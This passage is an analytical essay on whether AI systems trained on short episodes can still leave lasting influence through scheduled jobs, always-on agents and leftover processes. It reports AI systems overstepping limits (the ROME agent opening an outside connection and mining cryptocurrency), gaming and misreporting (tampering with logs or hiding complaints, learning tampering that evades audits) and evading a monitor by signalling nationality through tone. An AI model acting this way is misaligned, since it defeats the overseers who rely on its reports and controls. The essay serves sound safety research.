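The confinement argument is about an AI system's "influence", and people may draw a strong, a middle or a weak conclusion from it. The strong conclusion is that the system's effects are short-lived. The middle conclusion is that its effects may last, but nothing it leaves behind keeps pushing the world towards a particular outcome. The weak conclusion is that the system has no long-term goals.

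The weak conclusion follows from P1 and P2 alone, and adds little to P2. Barak and Edelman need little more than this conclusion to deny that short-term systems would themselves plot a takeover, and they accept that such systems can pose many other risks. Glass goes further and calls the whole approach safe. But his argument is about hostile acts, and a system with no motive for hostility can still set up a harmful nightly job by mistake.

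The argument needs P4 to reach the middle conclusion. P1 and P2 describe the system, which no longer acts on its goals once it has stopped. Whether the steering continues depends on what the system left behind. For example, a shopkeeper might ask for a program that checks a rival's prices every hour and undercuts them by a penny. The coding system builds it, the tests pass, and the system stops. The system may have aimed only at passing the tests, yet the program goes on adjusting the shop's prices all year. Someone could reply that the program is not really steering, or that the steering belongs to the shopkeeper rather than the system. Both replies defend P4, and P1 and P2 cannot settle whether they succeed.

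The strong conclusion does not follow even from all four premises. P4 is about steering, but an effect can last without steering. The one-off script runs once, and the files it deletes stay deleted. To rule out all lasting influence, the argument would also need the premise that only steering has lasting effects, and the deleted files are a counterexample to that premise.

A defender could make the weaker claim that a coding system has lasting influence only through code that reviewers accepted. That is sensible, but it gives up most of what was distinctive about the argument, because the reviewers would then be the protection, as in P3, and it would matter much less how long the system had worked.

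Writers on short-term AI usually leave P4, the premise that a product stops acting when its maker does, unstated. Barak and Edelman discuss how systems come to have goals and how people evaluate their products, but they don't claim P4. Drexler's services continue after the task of developing them has ended. Cohen comes closest to P4 when he says that his boxed agent would only bother to affect a very narrow slice of space and time, but he is describing the agent's incentives and assumes that its actions have later consequences.

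Anyone who treats a finding about a system's goals as a finding about its influence is assuming P4, perhaps without noticing. P4 can fail for a coding system because some of the things it makes can act after it stops. The assumption is natural because it holds in many familiar cases. A driver who gets out of the car is no longer steering it, and a chess program that halts makes no more moves.

### How well P1 describes systems in 2026

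P1 fitted the language models that Glass had in mind, which produced a piece of text and stopped. It still fits much ordinary coding work, in which a person assigns a repair, the system works for minutes or hours, and tests or a reviewer soon determine whether the result is acceptable. The public evidence that Zhu and Cai reviewed is consistent with this, but it includes little about what companies do in private, and bounded episodes are easier to study.

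The most capable systems now take on larger tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. As with METR's measure, the few days refer to human working time, not the system's running time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Someone who intervenes can correct the system partway through, so a longer task does not necessarily mean a longer wait for feedback.

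P1 also assumes that episodes are separate, but agents that share a board can pass work on to one another. A limit on each agent's running time would not then limit how long their joint effort lasts. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July, but these dates are not enough to work out how long any single agent ran.

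The claim about scoring is harder for outsiders to check, because developers publish little about the feedback windows they use. Quick feedback is still attractive for the reason Barak and Edelman's formula illustrates, and many software tests return a result within seconds. However, Drexler describes how developers can pool data from many running copies of a system to build an improved version. If the data include how well their code performed weeks after delivery, the feedback window extends well past the episode, even though every run is short.

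P1 therefore describes routine coding tasks fairly well, but it may not describe the most ambitious agent work. Tightening it would not remove the problem of persistent programs. The system in the example set up the nightly job in three minutes and received its score a minute later. This satisfies P1 on any reasonable reading, yet the job will continue to run every night.

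## How much an unattended program can steer

Each night, the job that deletes old files checks files created after its author finished writing it, and deletes some of them. This poses a problem for P4, the premise that a system's steering of the world stops when the system stops. A defender of P4 can correctly reply that the job only carries out a choice its author made earlier, but that choice covered much more than it appears to.

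### One decision, 2,046 situations

Imagine a program that controls the pump on a water tank. A float switch in the tank has two values, high and low. The program reads the switch, runs the pump or leaves it off for an hour, and repeats this until it has acted 10 times. What it does each time may depend on every reading so far. Before the first action there are 2 possible records of readings, before the second there are 4, and before the tenth there are 1,024. In all, the program could face

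2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046

different situations, and its code settles what the pump does in every one of them, although a single run meets only 10. With two options in each situation, there are 2^2046 ways for such a program to behave, a number with 616 digits. The author picks one of them before the first reading arrives.

Decision theorists call this choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to everything the decision-maker might observe. Choosing a policy at the start leads to the same actions as deciding every hour, if the person deciding would see only the same readings, have only the same two options and want the same thing throughout. In practice, an author who sat beside the tank all day might add a great deal to the program, because they could smell that the water had gone bad, see smoke coming from the pump, or change their mind about how full the tank should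 be.

A complete table of answers for the 2,046 situations needs one bit for each, or less than 256 bytes in total. With 60 readings instead of 10, the table would take up about 288 petabytes. Because tables soon become impractical, programmers write something closer to what decision theorists call a finite-state controller. It has a fixed number of internal states, each state specifies an action, and each new reading determines the next state. If the pump should run only after three low readings in a row, the controller needs four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more consecutive low readings. However long it runs, it specifies an action for every possible record of readings, but it distinguishes only four cases.

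So the code settles far more cases than its author foresees. Whoever wrote the four-state controller may have thought only about a dry week and a wet week, but the code also determines what the pump does when the switch flickers between high and low all night. The pump does nothing unless three low readings happen to come in a row, which the author might have rejected if asked.

### Timers, thermostats and planners

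Programs differ in how much of the world their policies respond to. Suppose someone wants to keep frost out of a greenhouse while they are away for the winter.

An open-loop program does not read the state of the world, so its actions stay the same whatever happens after its author leaves. An open-loop program for the heater would switch it on at 10 p.m. and off at 6 a.m. every night, whether the night was mild or freezing. Joe's reminder is also open-loop, since cron sends it whether or not Joe has children at home. Open-loop programs can still have very large effects. For example, a job can wipe a disk at midnight without any information about what is on it.

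A closed-loop program reads the state of the world and adjusts what it does. A simple example is a thermostat that turns the heater on below 5°C and off above 7°C. If a visitor leaves the door open in January, the heater runs for longer and the temperature recovers, even though the author never learns about the door. The shopkeeper's program that undercuts a rival by a penny works the same way. The thermostat still can't handle some failures. If the heating element burns out, it switches the dead heater on and leaves it on until spring.

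A planner has a model of how its actions change things and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A planner for the greenhouse might use the weather forecast and electricity prices to compare thousands of heating schedules, then carry out the first step of the best one before planning again. It might heat the greenhouse at three in the afternoon because a hard frost is due at midnight and power is cheap at three. The author supplied a goal, a model and a list of permitted actions, but no instruction to heat at that time. If the list includes telephoning a neighbour and the model allows for broken heaters, the planner can also deal with the burnt-out element.

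All three programs are policies in the formal sense, and the author chose them before leaving. The thermostat still brings the greenhouse back to the same few degrees from many different starting points, and it compensates for events that nobody predicted. A thrown stone, by contrast, does not change course when its target moves. A defender of P4 could say that the steering took place when the author chose the programs, and that everything afterwards is only a consequence of that choice. But if the thermostat's corrections don't count as steering, P4 becomes true by definition, and we can no longer use it to predict what will happen to the greenhouse in February.

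### Two limits on control

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described one limit on any such program in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and the program has R possible responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of outcomes cannot fall below

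D / R.

The greenhouse will end up at no fewer than 4 different temperatures if its heater has 3 settings and there are 12 kinds of winter night. The program must use at least one setting for 4 or more kinds of night, and each of those kinds will produce a different temperature. Holding the greenhouse at exactly one temperature would take 12 settings.

The assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes often fails, which helps small programs. In a well-insulated house, cold and mild nights have nearly the same effect, so a cruder heater will do. Data centre staff do something similar for software by keeping the power, network and operating system steady. But an unattended program's responses stay fixed while new disturbances keep turning up, such as a renamed folder, a new file format or a change to a supplier's invoices. Any disturbance for which the program has no suitable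 response can alter the outcome.

A second limit concerns information. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much feedback can add to what a fixed action achieves. They measured disorder by entropy, the uncertainty about which state a system is in, counted in bits. Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here X is the state of the system before the action, and C is the controller's choice of action. ΔH is the entropy before the action minus the entropy after it, so a larger value means more uncertainty removed. ΔH_closed is the reduction with feedback, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any fixed action could achieve for any initial probability distribution of X. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller's choice, the number of bits that knowing one would give about the other. Feedback can therefore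 beat the best open-loop control by no more than the information the controller has gathered and used. The proof adds the limits on two steps. The reading removes at most I(X;C) of the uncertainty, and the action that follows removes at most ΔH_open of what remains.

A program controls a valve that is equally likely to be open or shut, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The program can either flip the valve or leave it alone. Always flipping it or never flipping it leaves the odds at 50–50, so ΔH_open is 0. With a perfect sensor, the program gains 1 bit of information, flips the valve only when it is open, and removes all the uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, its reading carries 0.531 bits of information, and the valve ends up shut 90 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the reduction is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the most that the bound allows.

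If the program also had a command that shut the valve regardless of its position, it could do the whole job without a sensor, and ΔH_open would be 1. A disk-wiping job can have a large effect without gathering any information for the same reason. Entropy measures only how narrow the range of results is, so a program that reliably empties the wrong folder scores the same as one that reliably empties the right one.

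Neither limit depends on the author being present, which is what matters for P4. Ashby's law depends on the program's responses, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound depends on its fixed actions and its readings. An author who stayed at the keyboard with the same valve and the same faulty sensor could do no better than the program. Touchette and Lloyd's bound also applies to each action separately. The author supplies only the rule for using the readings, and a program that reads a two-valued sensor every five minutes can take in up to 105,120 bits in a year, all of them after the author has gone.

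When the author is absent, the program loses everything the author could have noticed or done beyond its own sensors and responses. For a thermostat, that is nearly everything the author could notice or do. P4 is therefore false for closed-loop programs, but for most of them it is false only over a narrow range, such as one temperature, one price or one folder.

### When the job calls a language model

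A scheduled job can steer much more if it sends a prompt to a language model and lets the model act on its answer. Instead of a command that deletes files by age, the entry might start an agent with the instruction "Tidy this folder." The agent can read the files' contents as well as their dates, and it can move a file, ask a question or write a new script. It judges what to do at every run, whereas an ordinary script follows the judgement its author made when writing it. If signed contracts start to appear in the folder, the agent might recognise them and leave them alone.

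AI companies now sell this as a standard feature. According to OpenAI's help pages, a user can set a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly after ChatGPT's agent finishes it, and each repetition counts against the user's monthly message limit. OpenAI's *Codex*, the documentation index for its coding agent, lists an Automations feature for scheduling recurring tasks. The user chooses the task and schedule, much as with cron, but lets the model choose the actions.

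Always-on agents leave more to the model. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents with their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and one of OpenAI's examples is an agent that notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. When it has no assigned work, a Dot does "proactive research" through connections that let it read but not send messages or change anything. The user sets rules for what it may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. In Ashby's terms, these rules reduce the range of responses open to the agent but not what it can observe.

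OpenAI has also experimented with letting Codex control its own schedule. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, links to the code in OpenAI's public repository. Gizmodo reported that the "Persistent mode" in this code would keep Codex working until a user put it to sleep, and that the agent could create follow-up tasks for itself. According to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the experiment but did not plan to launch the mode soon. At the end of August 2026, the mode was in OpenAI's code but had not been released as a product.

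*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, a blog post about the code, describes an agent closer to the cloud function that runs for two seconds every five minutes than to the constantly running agent some headlines suggested. The agent wakes, checks the state of its work, acts if needed and goes back to sleep. It wakes every one to three minutes while work is active and waits longer when progress is slow. Before each sleep it records its goal, the recent status of the work, the conditions for finishing and the time of its next check.

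The post sorts background agents by who decides when they run and who keeps the list of tasks. With cron or Codex Automations, a person does both. In Persistent mode the model would do both, within OpenAI's instructions. Under one of these, persistence "does not broaden" what the agent has permission to do, so it must still ask before it changes anything outside its original task. Under another, it may not end a monitoring task early when the user has asked for continuing surveillance, so such a task could run up costs indefinitely.

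Those restrictions are sentences in a prompt, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them. Restoring judgement to an unattended program also doesn't ensure that the judgement is good. The post cites ProAgentBench, a test built from more than 28,000 real-world events, in which the best model correctly decided whether to step in and help at a given moment 64.4 per cent of the time. An agent that wakes every two minutes makes that kind of decision 30 times an hour.

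In Persistent mode, the model reads a note containing a goal each time it wakes, so every later run takes up that goal again. This holds even though each waking period might be short enough to satisfy P1, and the model might have no lasting goals of its own, as P2 claims. If a coding system installs a nightly job that calls the same model with a goal in the prompt, each run uses the same kind of judgement that went into writing the job. One could say that the system has not really stopped, or that it has left behind a subagent, a separate system that goes on acting towards a goal. Either way, the steering continues after the first episode ends.

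### What an agent keeps between runs

*Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, defines an agent as always-on if its behaviour depends on lasting state from earlier interactions, whether or not it runs continuously. That state includes memories, lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, stored credentials and the conditions that trigger action. If an agent resets after each task, it can be argued that the agent is behaving well as long as its current prompt is clean and it has permission for its current actions. Ding and colleagues argue that this no longer holds once stored state can authorise later behaviour.

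Old decisions stored in an agent's memory can override its present judgement. An agent may save a procedure that worked once and repeat it where it no longer fits. A summary from months ago may outweigh fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory during one ordinary session, and, like a scheduled job, the text may take effect long after that session ends.

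When a job calls a model, whoever or whatever wrote the job's stored state has already settled part of its conduct. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works on such agents and found that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it, repairing it or giving it up. They describe the collection as a map of the field and not a complete count, so it is better evidence of where research has gone than of how often agents go wrong.

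OpenClaw is software for running AI agents that people can reach through chat services such as Slack and Telegram. It can start work without a new request through automations, which are scheduled jobs, and heartbeats, which are recurring turns in the agent's main session. In OpenClaw's product documentation, *Background tasks* describes a separate ledger that records detached work. The ledger includes every automation run but no heartbeat turns. Automation entries produce no notifications of their own by default, because the scheduler delivers the results separately.

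The ledger marks a task as "lost" if, after a five-minute grace period, the software that was running it has no trustworthy record of it. OpenClaw deletes the entries for finished tasks after 7 days and those for lost tasks after 24 hours. If a monthly job finishes on the first, its ledger entry is gone by the ninth, about three weeks before the next run, although OpenClaw also keeps a separate history of automation runs. An operator can cancel most running tasks from the command line. For some subagents that run inside another company's software, such as Codex, OpenClaw can observe the work but does not allow it to be cancelled this way, so the operator has to stop it from the parent session. These are sensible engineering choices, but someone who inherits the machine might see only part of what its agents have been doing.

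### Decay

Most unattended programs do not run for ever. Passwords and security certificates expire, other services change their interfaces, disks fill up, and credit cards lapse. Suppose a job has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good in any month. The chance that it is still running after n months is

0.95^n,

which is 54 per cent after one year, 29 per cent after two and about 5 per cent after five. If an AI system installed 1,000 such jobs and nobody repaired them, only about two would still be running after ten years.

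A defender of P4 might find this somewhat reassuring, since steering that fades in a year or two is less worrying than steering that lasts for decades. But if the author's run takes three minutes and the job it installs still works a year later, the job has lasted about 175,000 times as long as the run.

The 5 per cent figure is invented and assumes that every job is equally fragile. Suppose instead that half the jobs have a 9 per cent monthly chance of failure and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average at the start is still 5 per cent, but most of the fragile jobs soon fail, so 44 per cent of the original jobs are still running after two years and 28 per cent after five. A simple script on a machine that nobody updates may well be one of the sturdy ones.

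Agents seem at first to depend on more things than scripts do. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Codex settings* (2026), Codex may stop working if the user's computer goes to sleep. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that users can give the cloud version credentials that expire automatically. An agent also needs a model, and providers retire old ones. If the provider puts a new model behind the same name, the job keeps running but may behave differently, even though nobody has edited it.

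Unlike a fixed script, an agent may be able to repair itself. When a website moves the price to a different part of the page, a script that looks in the old place fails, while an agent can read the page and find the price. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose an agent that watches for changes between tasks and creates "lifecycle tasks" to revise its own procedures. They note that a single failure proves little, but repeated failures after an interface has changed suggest that the procedure is out of date. The paper presents a conceptual framework with a case study and does not measure how long such an agent would last. It also cites evaluations in which agents ran for tens of hours on one complex task and their progress often levelled off.

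A second kind of decay occurs when a program keeps running but fits its surroundings less and less. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large software systems such as IBM's OS/360, stated in his first law of software evolution that a program in real-world use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. A payroll program, for example, goes out of date whenever the tax rules change. Lehman excluded programs that only have to meet a fixed specification, such as a routine for calculating square roots.

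Lehman based his laws on large systems that teams were actively maintaining, so the laws are only a rough guide to a ten-line script. They also concern usefulness, and a program can keep running after it has lost all its usefulness. The folder job, for example, did the most harm after its surroundings had changed. Lehman's law is therefore a reason to expect unattended programs to stop serving their authors' purposes, but not to stop affecting the world.

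### Programs that outlived their operators

Some abandoned malware has run for many years. Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008, infected millions of machines. In 2009 a coalition of companies and researchers blocked many of the internet addresses it could fetch instructions from. Researchers still counted hundreds of thousands of infected machines in 2015, long after the worm's creators had stopped making any visible use of it.

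PlugX is a family of programs for controlling other people's computers. One version copied itself onto USB drives, and its operators eventually abandoned the server that sent it commands. When the French security company Sekoia acquired that server's internet address for $7 in September 2023, infected machines were still contacting it for instructions. Sekoia counted between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacting the server every day, and about 2.5 million over six months. The number of infected computers may be different, because one computer may use several addresses over time and many can share a single address.

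Neither program did much steering in this period. The abandoned copies of PlugX requested commands, received none, and copied themselves onto any USB drive they could. But they could still be controlled. Sekoia, a company that had no part in writing them, paid $7 for the ability to send them commands and, fortunately, wanted to remove the infection.

Copying explains much of the survival of Conficker and PlugX. If 20 copies lose one and make one each month, the population stays at 20, even though each copy is as fragile as the jobs in the 5 per cent example. An ordinary scheduled job has only one copy and doesn't hide from the people who might delete it. Conficker and PlugX are also well known partly because they lasted, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

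In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission and help from Sekoia and the French authorities, had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department attributed this version to hackers paid by the Chinese government. The operation used a self-delete command that the malware's developers had built in.

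## Whether short-term scoring gives a reason to write lasting programs

An unattended program can keep acting for years, but an AI system needs a reason to write one. P1 and P2 together suggest that a system working in short episodes has no such reason. If developers score its programs only on their first hour, and the system has come to aim only at results within that hour, a program that acts next year is of no use to it. As Glass argued, this holds even for a system that knows exactly how to write and hide such a program.

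But such a system also gains nothing by preventing lasting effects, so it has no reason to add an end date to a job, stop a process it no longer needs, or check what a script will do once its surroundings change.

### Two programs with the same score

A shop wants its daily sales copied into a spreadsheet, and a coding system could write either of two programs to do this. Both start a helper process that watches for new sales. Program A stops the helper once the figures are in, while program B leaves it running. The tests check the spreadsheet during the first hour and give each program 0.90. A system that chooses programs only by their scores has no reason to prefer either, so something else determines which one it writes. It may follow the habits of the human programmers whose code it learned from, who sometimes forget to stop processes they started.

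Stopping the helper may also cost something, because developers often reward speed or brevity. If the clean-up lowers the score by 0.01, A earns 0.89 and B still earns 0.90, so training favours B. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a system writes A with probability p, and each update changes the log-odds of A (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) by an average amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(R_A − R_B),

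where R_A and R_B are the two scores. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.01) = −0.0025. The push is tiny, but on average it always goes the same way. With a step size of 1, about 1,330 updates would bring the chance of A down from 50 to 10 per cent.

A defender could reply that real scores are too noisy for 0.01 to matter. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 7,200 runs of each program for a gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors. A large training run could pick up the difference, but a small one might never do so, and the system's earlier habits would then determine which program it writes.

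Some real penalties are bigger than this. A coding experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) took 0.002 off the score for every character of code. The Python instruction `worker.terminate()`, which stops a helper process, has 18 characters and would have lowered the score by 0.036. The exercises used no helper processes, so the experiment is not evidence that the penalty left any running.

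Developers can reverse the incentive by checking for leftovers within the feedback window. If the score drops by 0.05 for a running helper, A earns 0.89 and B, which leaves one running, earns 0.85. This works only for the leftovers that the check covers. A check of running processes, for example, would miss a new line in a cron table.

Developers could also train the system to care about what happens later. Carlsmith points out that AI companies already try to do this when they train models to be harmless. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the company wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would not go off for ten years. This training deliberately works against P2. If a system minds that its script will delete contracts next March, it has a goal beyond the episode and does not fit P2 perfectly.

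### Lasting programs without long-term goals

The most common reason a system writes a lasting program is that a user asks for one, as the shopkeeper did with the program that undercuts a rival's prices. P1 and P2 can both be true of the system that wrote it.

A system can even serve a person's ambitious long-term goal without having such a goal itself. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year. They can't work out how, but they can recognise a good next step. They consult an AI system that cares only about their reaction to each suggestion. As long as it cannot seize control of the reward, its best way to please them is to suggest steps that lead towards the billion. Carlsmith thinks this is quite a bit safer than building a system that itself wants to make the billion.

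Other lasting programs are left over from a task. A coding system might start a web server to check that a page displays properly, see the test pass, and finish without stopping the server. Training can hide this habit from developers. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on a coding agent called ROME, describes training in sandboxes, isolated environments that the training software can reset or close. A reset removes the server before it can cause problems, so the system has no chance to learn that leftover programs matter. On a customer's computer, which is not reset after every task, the server could keep running.

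A program can also raise the score during the feedback window and then keep running after it closes. Say the developer scores a system on whether a website stays up for an hour, and the site has a 10 per cent chance of crashing in that time. A restart supervisor brings the site back in under a second, raising the expected score from 0.90 to nearly 1. That gain is about ten times the amount by which cleaning up lowered the expected score in the earlier example, so training gives the system a positive reason to install the supervisor but no reason to set an end date for it, even if the site advertises a sale that ends on Sunday.

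P2 still offers some protection in these cases. The system did not choose the supervisor for what the supervisor would do next year, so any harm it does then will be accidental or come from what the user wanted. A system that deliberately plants programs to serve its own later purposes needs a goal that P2 rules out.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it extends past the incentivized episode. The basic argument against expecting such goals is that training can respond only to consequences that have already occurred. Training cannot penalise a system for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion, as Carlsmith notes, but it can lower the score of a system that gives up reward now for something later. This supports P2, whether an episode lasts five minutes or a month.

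Carlsmith nevertheless sees two ways these long-term goals could arise. First, they could be a by-product of training. A system that learns to repair invoices might come to want accurate accounts in general, even after the task ends. Second, they could arise because they make the system perform well in training. A system that wants something in the distant future has a reason to score highly now, since developers are then less likely to change its goals and more likely to give it power. The adjustments that raise its score could therefore strengthen the long-term goal. He calls performing well for such reasons "training-gaming".

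Christiano made a similar argument in his discussion with Barak and Edelman, who had argued that systems built for short-term work need not have long-term goals. He wrote that many different long-term goals would lead a capable system to score well, but very few short-term goals would. He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that this would become a serious problem, soon enough to matter and resistant to simple fixes. Edelman replied that a system with a suitable short-term goal can learn good tactics gradually over many episodes, while a system that scores well only as a means to something else has to work them out by reasoning each time, so he expected the short-term system to perform better. Both regarded their views as speculative.

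Carlsmith suspects that a system trained on month-long episodes is more likely to develop beyond-episode goals, because it gets used to thinking about distant consequences, though he admits that part of this is a hazy intuition. Developers may also create such goals on purpose using short episodes, by rewarding behaviour that they expect to have good results later. But their expectations can be imprecise. A manager may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also harm other people. Two systems with quite different long-term goals could then earn the same reward.

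Even a system that wants only reward may want it for more than its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes systems that seek reward only on the current episode from those that seek it for a larger "self", such as every model that shares the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Only the second kind would have a reason to leave a program on a shared machine to raise the scores of later copies.

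Some experimental evidence suggests that selection between systems can produce far-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer training loop sometimes produced it in small test problems, even though the inner loop rewarded only immediate results. A company that keeps whichever version of its coding system retains the most customers over a year is running a slow, informal outer loop. It is unknown whether this selection is strong enough to matter.

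### Tampering that people discover late

Christiano's other mechanism begins with a system that has only short-term goals. A business owner who wants good code can read what the system writes and ask it to explain its choices, or can run the code and see how much computing it uses and what customers report in the first hour. Christiano expects people to feel pressure to run it, because that is such a useful way to evaluate an engineer's code. But a system judged on the first hour's results can also score well by altering logs, or by faking or destroying customers' complaints.

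The owner later learns that the complaints were missing, perhaps by talking to customers directly, and adds the incident to the training data as an example of what not to do. This teaches the system either not to tamper or to avoid only the tampering that people later discover. The second lesson requires it to consider what people might find out over the coming months, so its goal horizon has grown even though every episode is as short as before. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a system learns the quirks of its training examples instead of the intended lesson.

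The same thing can happen through selection. Take 100 systems, of which 5 are honest, 5 tamper only when nobody will ever find out, and 90 tamper whenever it helps in the first hour. A monthly audit catches and removes half of the remaining careless ones. After five audits fewer than 3 of them are left on average, and the honest systems and the careful tamperers each make up about 39 per cent of the total. The audits have removed most of the tampering that people can see without making an honest system any more common than a careful tamperer. (The numbers are invented.)

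Lasting programs make it more likely that failures will be discovered late. If a company finds out in November that a job its coding system installed in March has been deleting contracts, it will want to train the system on that failure. The system might learn to write safer jobs, or jobs whose damage is harder to trace. Either way, it has now been trained on results from eight months after it wrote the job, which gives it a reason to take into account what its programs do after it stops.

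Edelman's main objection was that businesses would have to ignore the danger Christiano describes. They might ignore it because everything seemed to be going well, or because rivals who relied on quick results would otherwise beat them. Both explanations require the systems to hide their tampering almost perfectly. Edelman thought this would be very difficult even for a superhuman system, and that some of the damage would show and alarm people.

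Another commenter compared the problem to climate change, which governments and companies have been slow to address despite decades of evidence. Edelman answered that the harm from carbon emissions falls almost entirely on people other than the emitter, whereas a misbehaving AI system harms the company that uses it, much as a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts would. Companies take serious and expensive steps to avoid those problems.

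Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits, and he doubted that systems would be very good at it until somebody trained them to be. But he thought companies could quickly fix any problem common enough to affect their profits by training the system a little more. That extra training may teach the system to tamper more carefully. His wild guess was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

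This answers much of Edelman's objection, since the alert companies he describes are the ones that find the tampering and respond to it. Their response matters more than whether they notice. Barak suggested keeping training separate from deployment, so that a system stays "disinterested" in the code it writes for real use. That would interrupt the mechanism, but developers could no longer train on the failures that customers discover, which are some of the most informative.

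### What ROME did during training

The clearest published case of a coding agent doing unrequested work in training is that of ROME, which its developers describe in *Let It Flow*. They learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from their training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal network resources and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker.

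The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a connection from inside Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, which can let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic. It had also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither activity was part of the agent's tasks or necessary to complete them.

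The published account of the incident does not show that a connection or mining program outlasted the episode that started it. The recurring alerts could have come from the agent repeating the behaviour in new episodes, and this explanation best fits the match between traffic and episodes. An outside connection could in principle have let a program or person continue the work after the agent stopped, but the researchers report no such case.

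ROME is therefore weak evidence about lasting programs but better evidence about P2. The defence of P2 assumes that a system won't do something if it gains nothing from it, but this agent did elaborate things that its tasks did not require. The researchers call them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning with tools. That is an interpretation, since they do not show that mining or the outside connection raised the agent's score or served any goal. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions.

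The researchers then used the incidents to make training data. They sorted the incidents into types and built new tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job that tempts the agent to change protected system files. They paired these tasks with examples of safe behaviour. This resembles the first part of Christiano's mechanism, because people found a problem outside the normal scoring and fed it back into training. Showing the agent good conduct in new situations is gentler than penalising whatever the firewall caught, and may be less likely to teach it to avoid the firewall. The account of the incident includes no test that would distinguish careful evasion from real improvement.

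### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers who want P2 to hold for capable systems can shorten the horizon further, so that a system doesn't plan even for later steps of the same episode. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method for this, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of reward hacking, a system earns a high score through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

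Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose its action at step i so as to maximise

r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … ,

which is the present reward plus the later ones, usually discounted by a factor γ. MONA maximises only

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is an overseer's approval, an estimate made in advance of how much the action will help later. The system therefore learns foresight from someone else's judgement of its plans and not from seeing which plans paid off. The paper includes a proof that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence the states and rewards of later steps, because nothing it optimises depends on them. It does have an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

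The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards, so the difference was how far into the future training counted those rewards.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. This is close to Barak and Edelman's example of a system that writes a faulty test to make later rewards easy. Over ten repetitions of each method, MONA led to lower scores in training but better code on the separate tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write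 incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement, and they think this may have affected its learning in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone without the monitor catching it. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model's score was roughly the best possible without using nationality.

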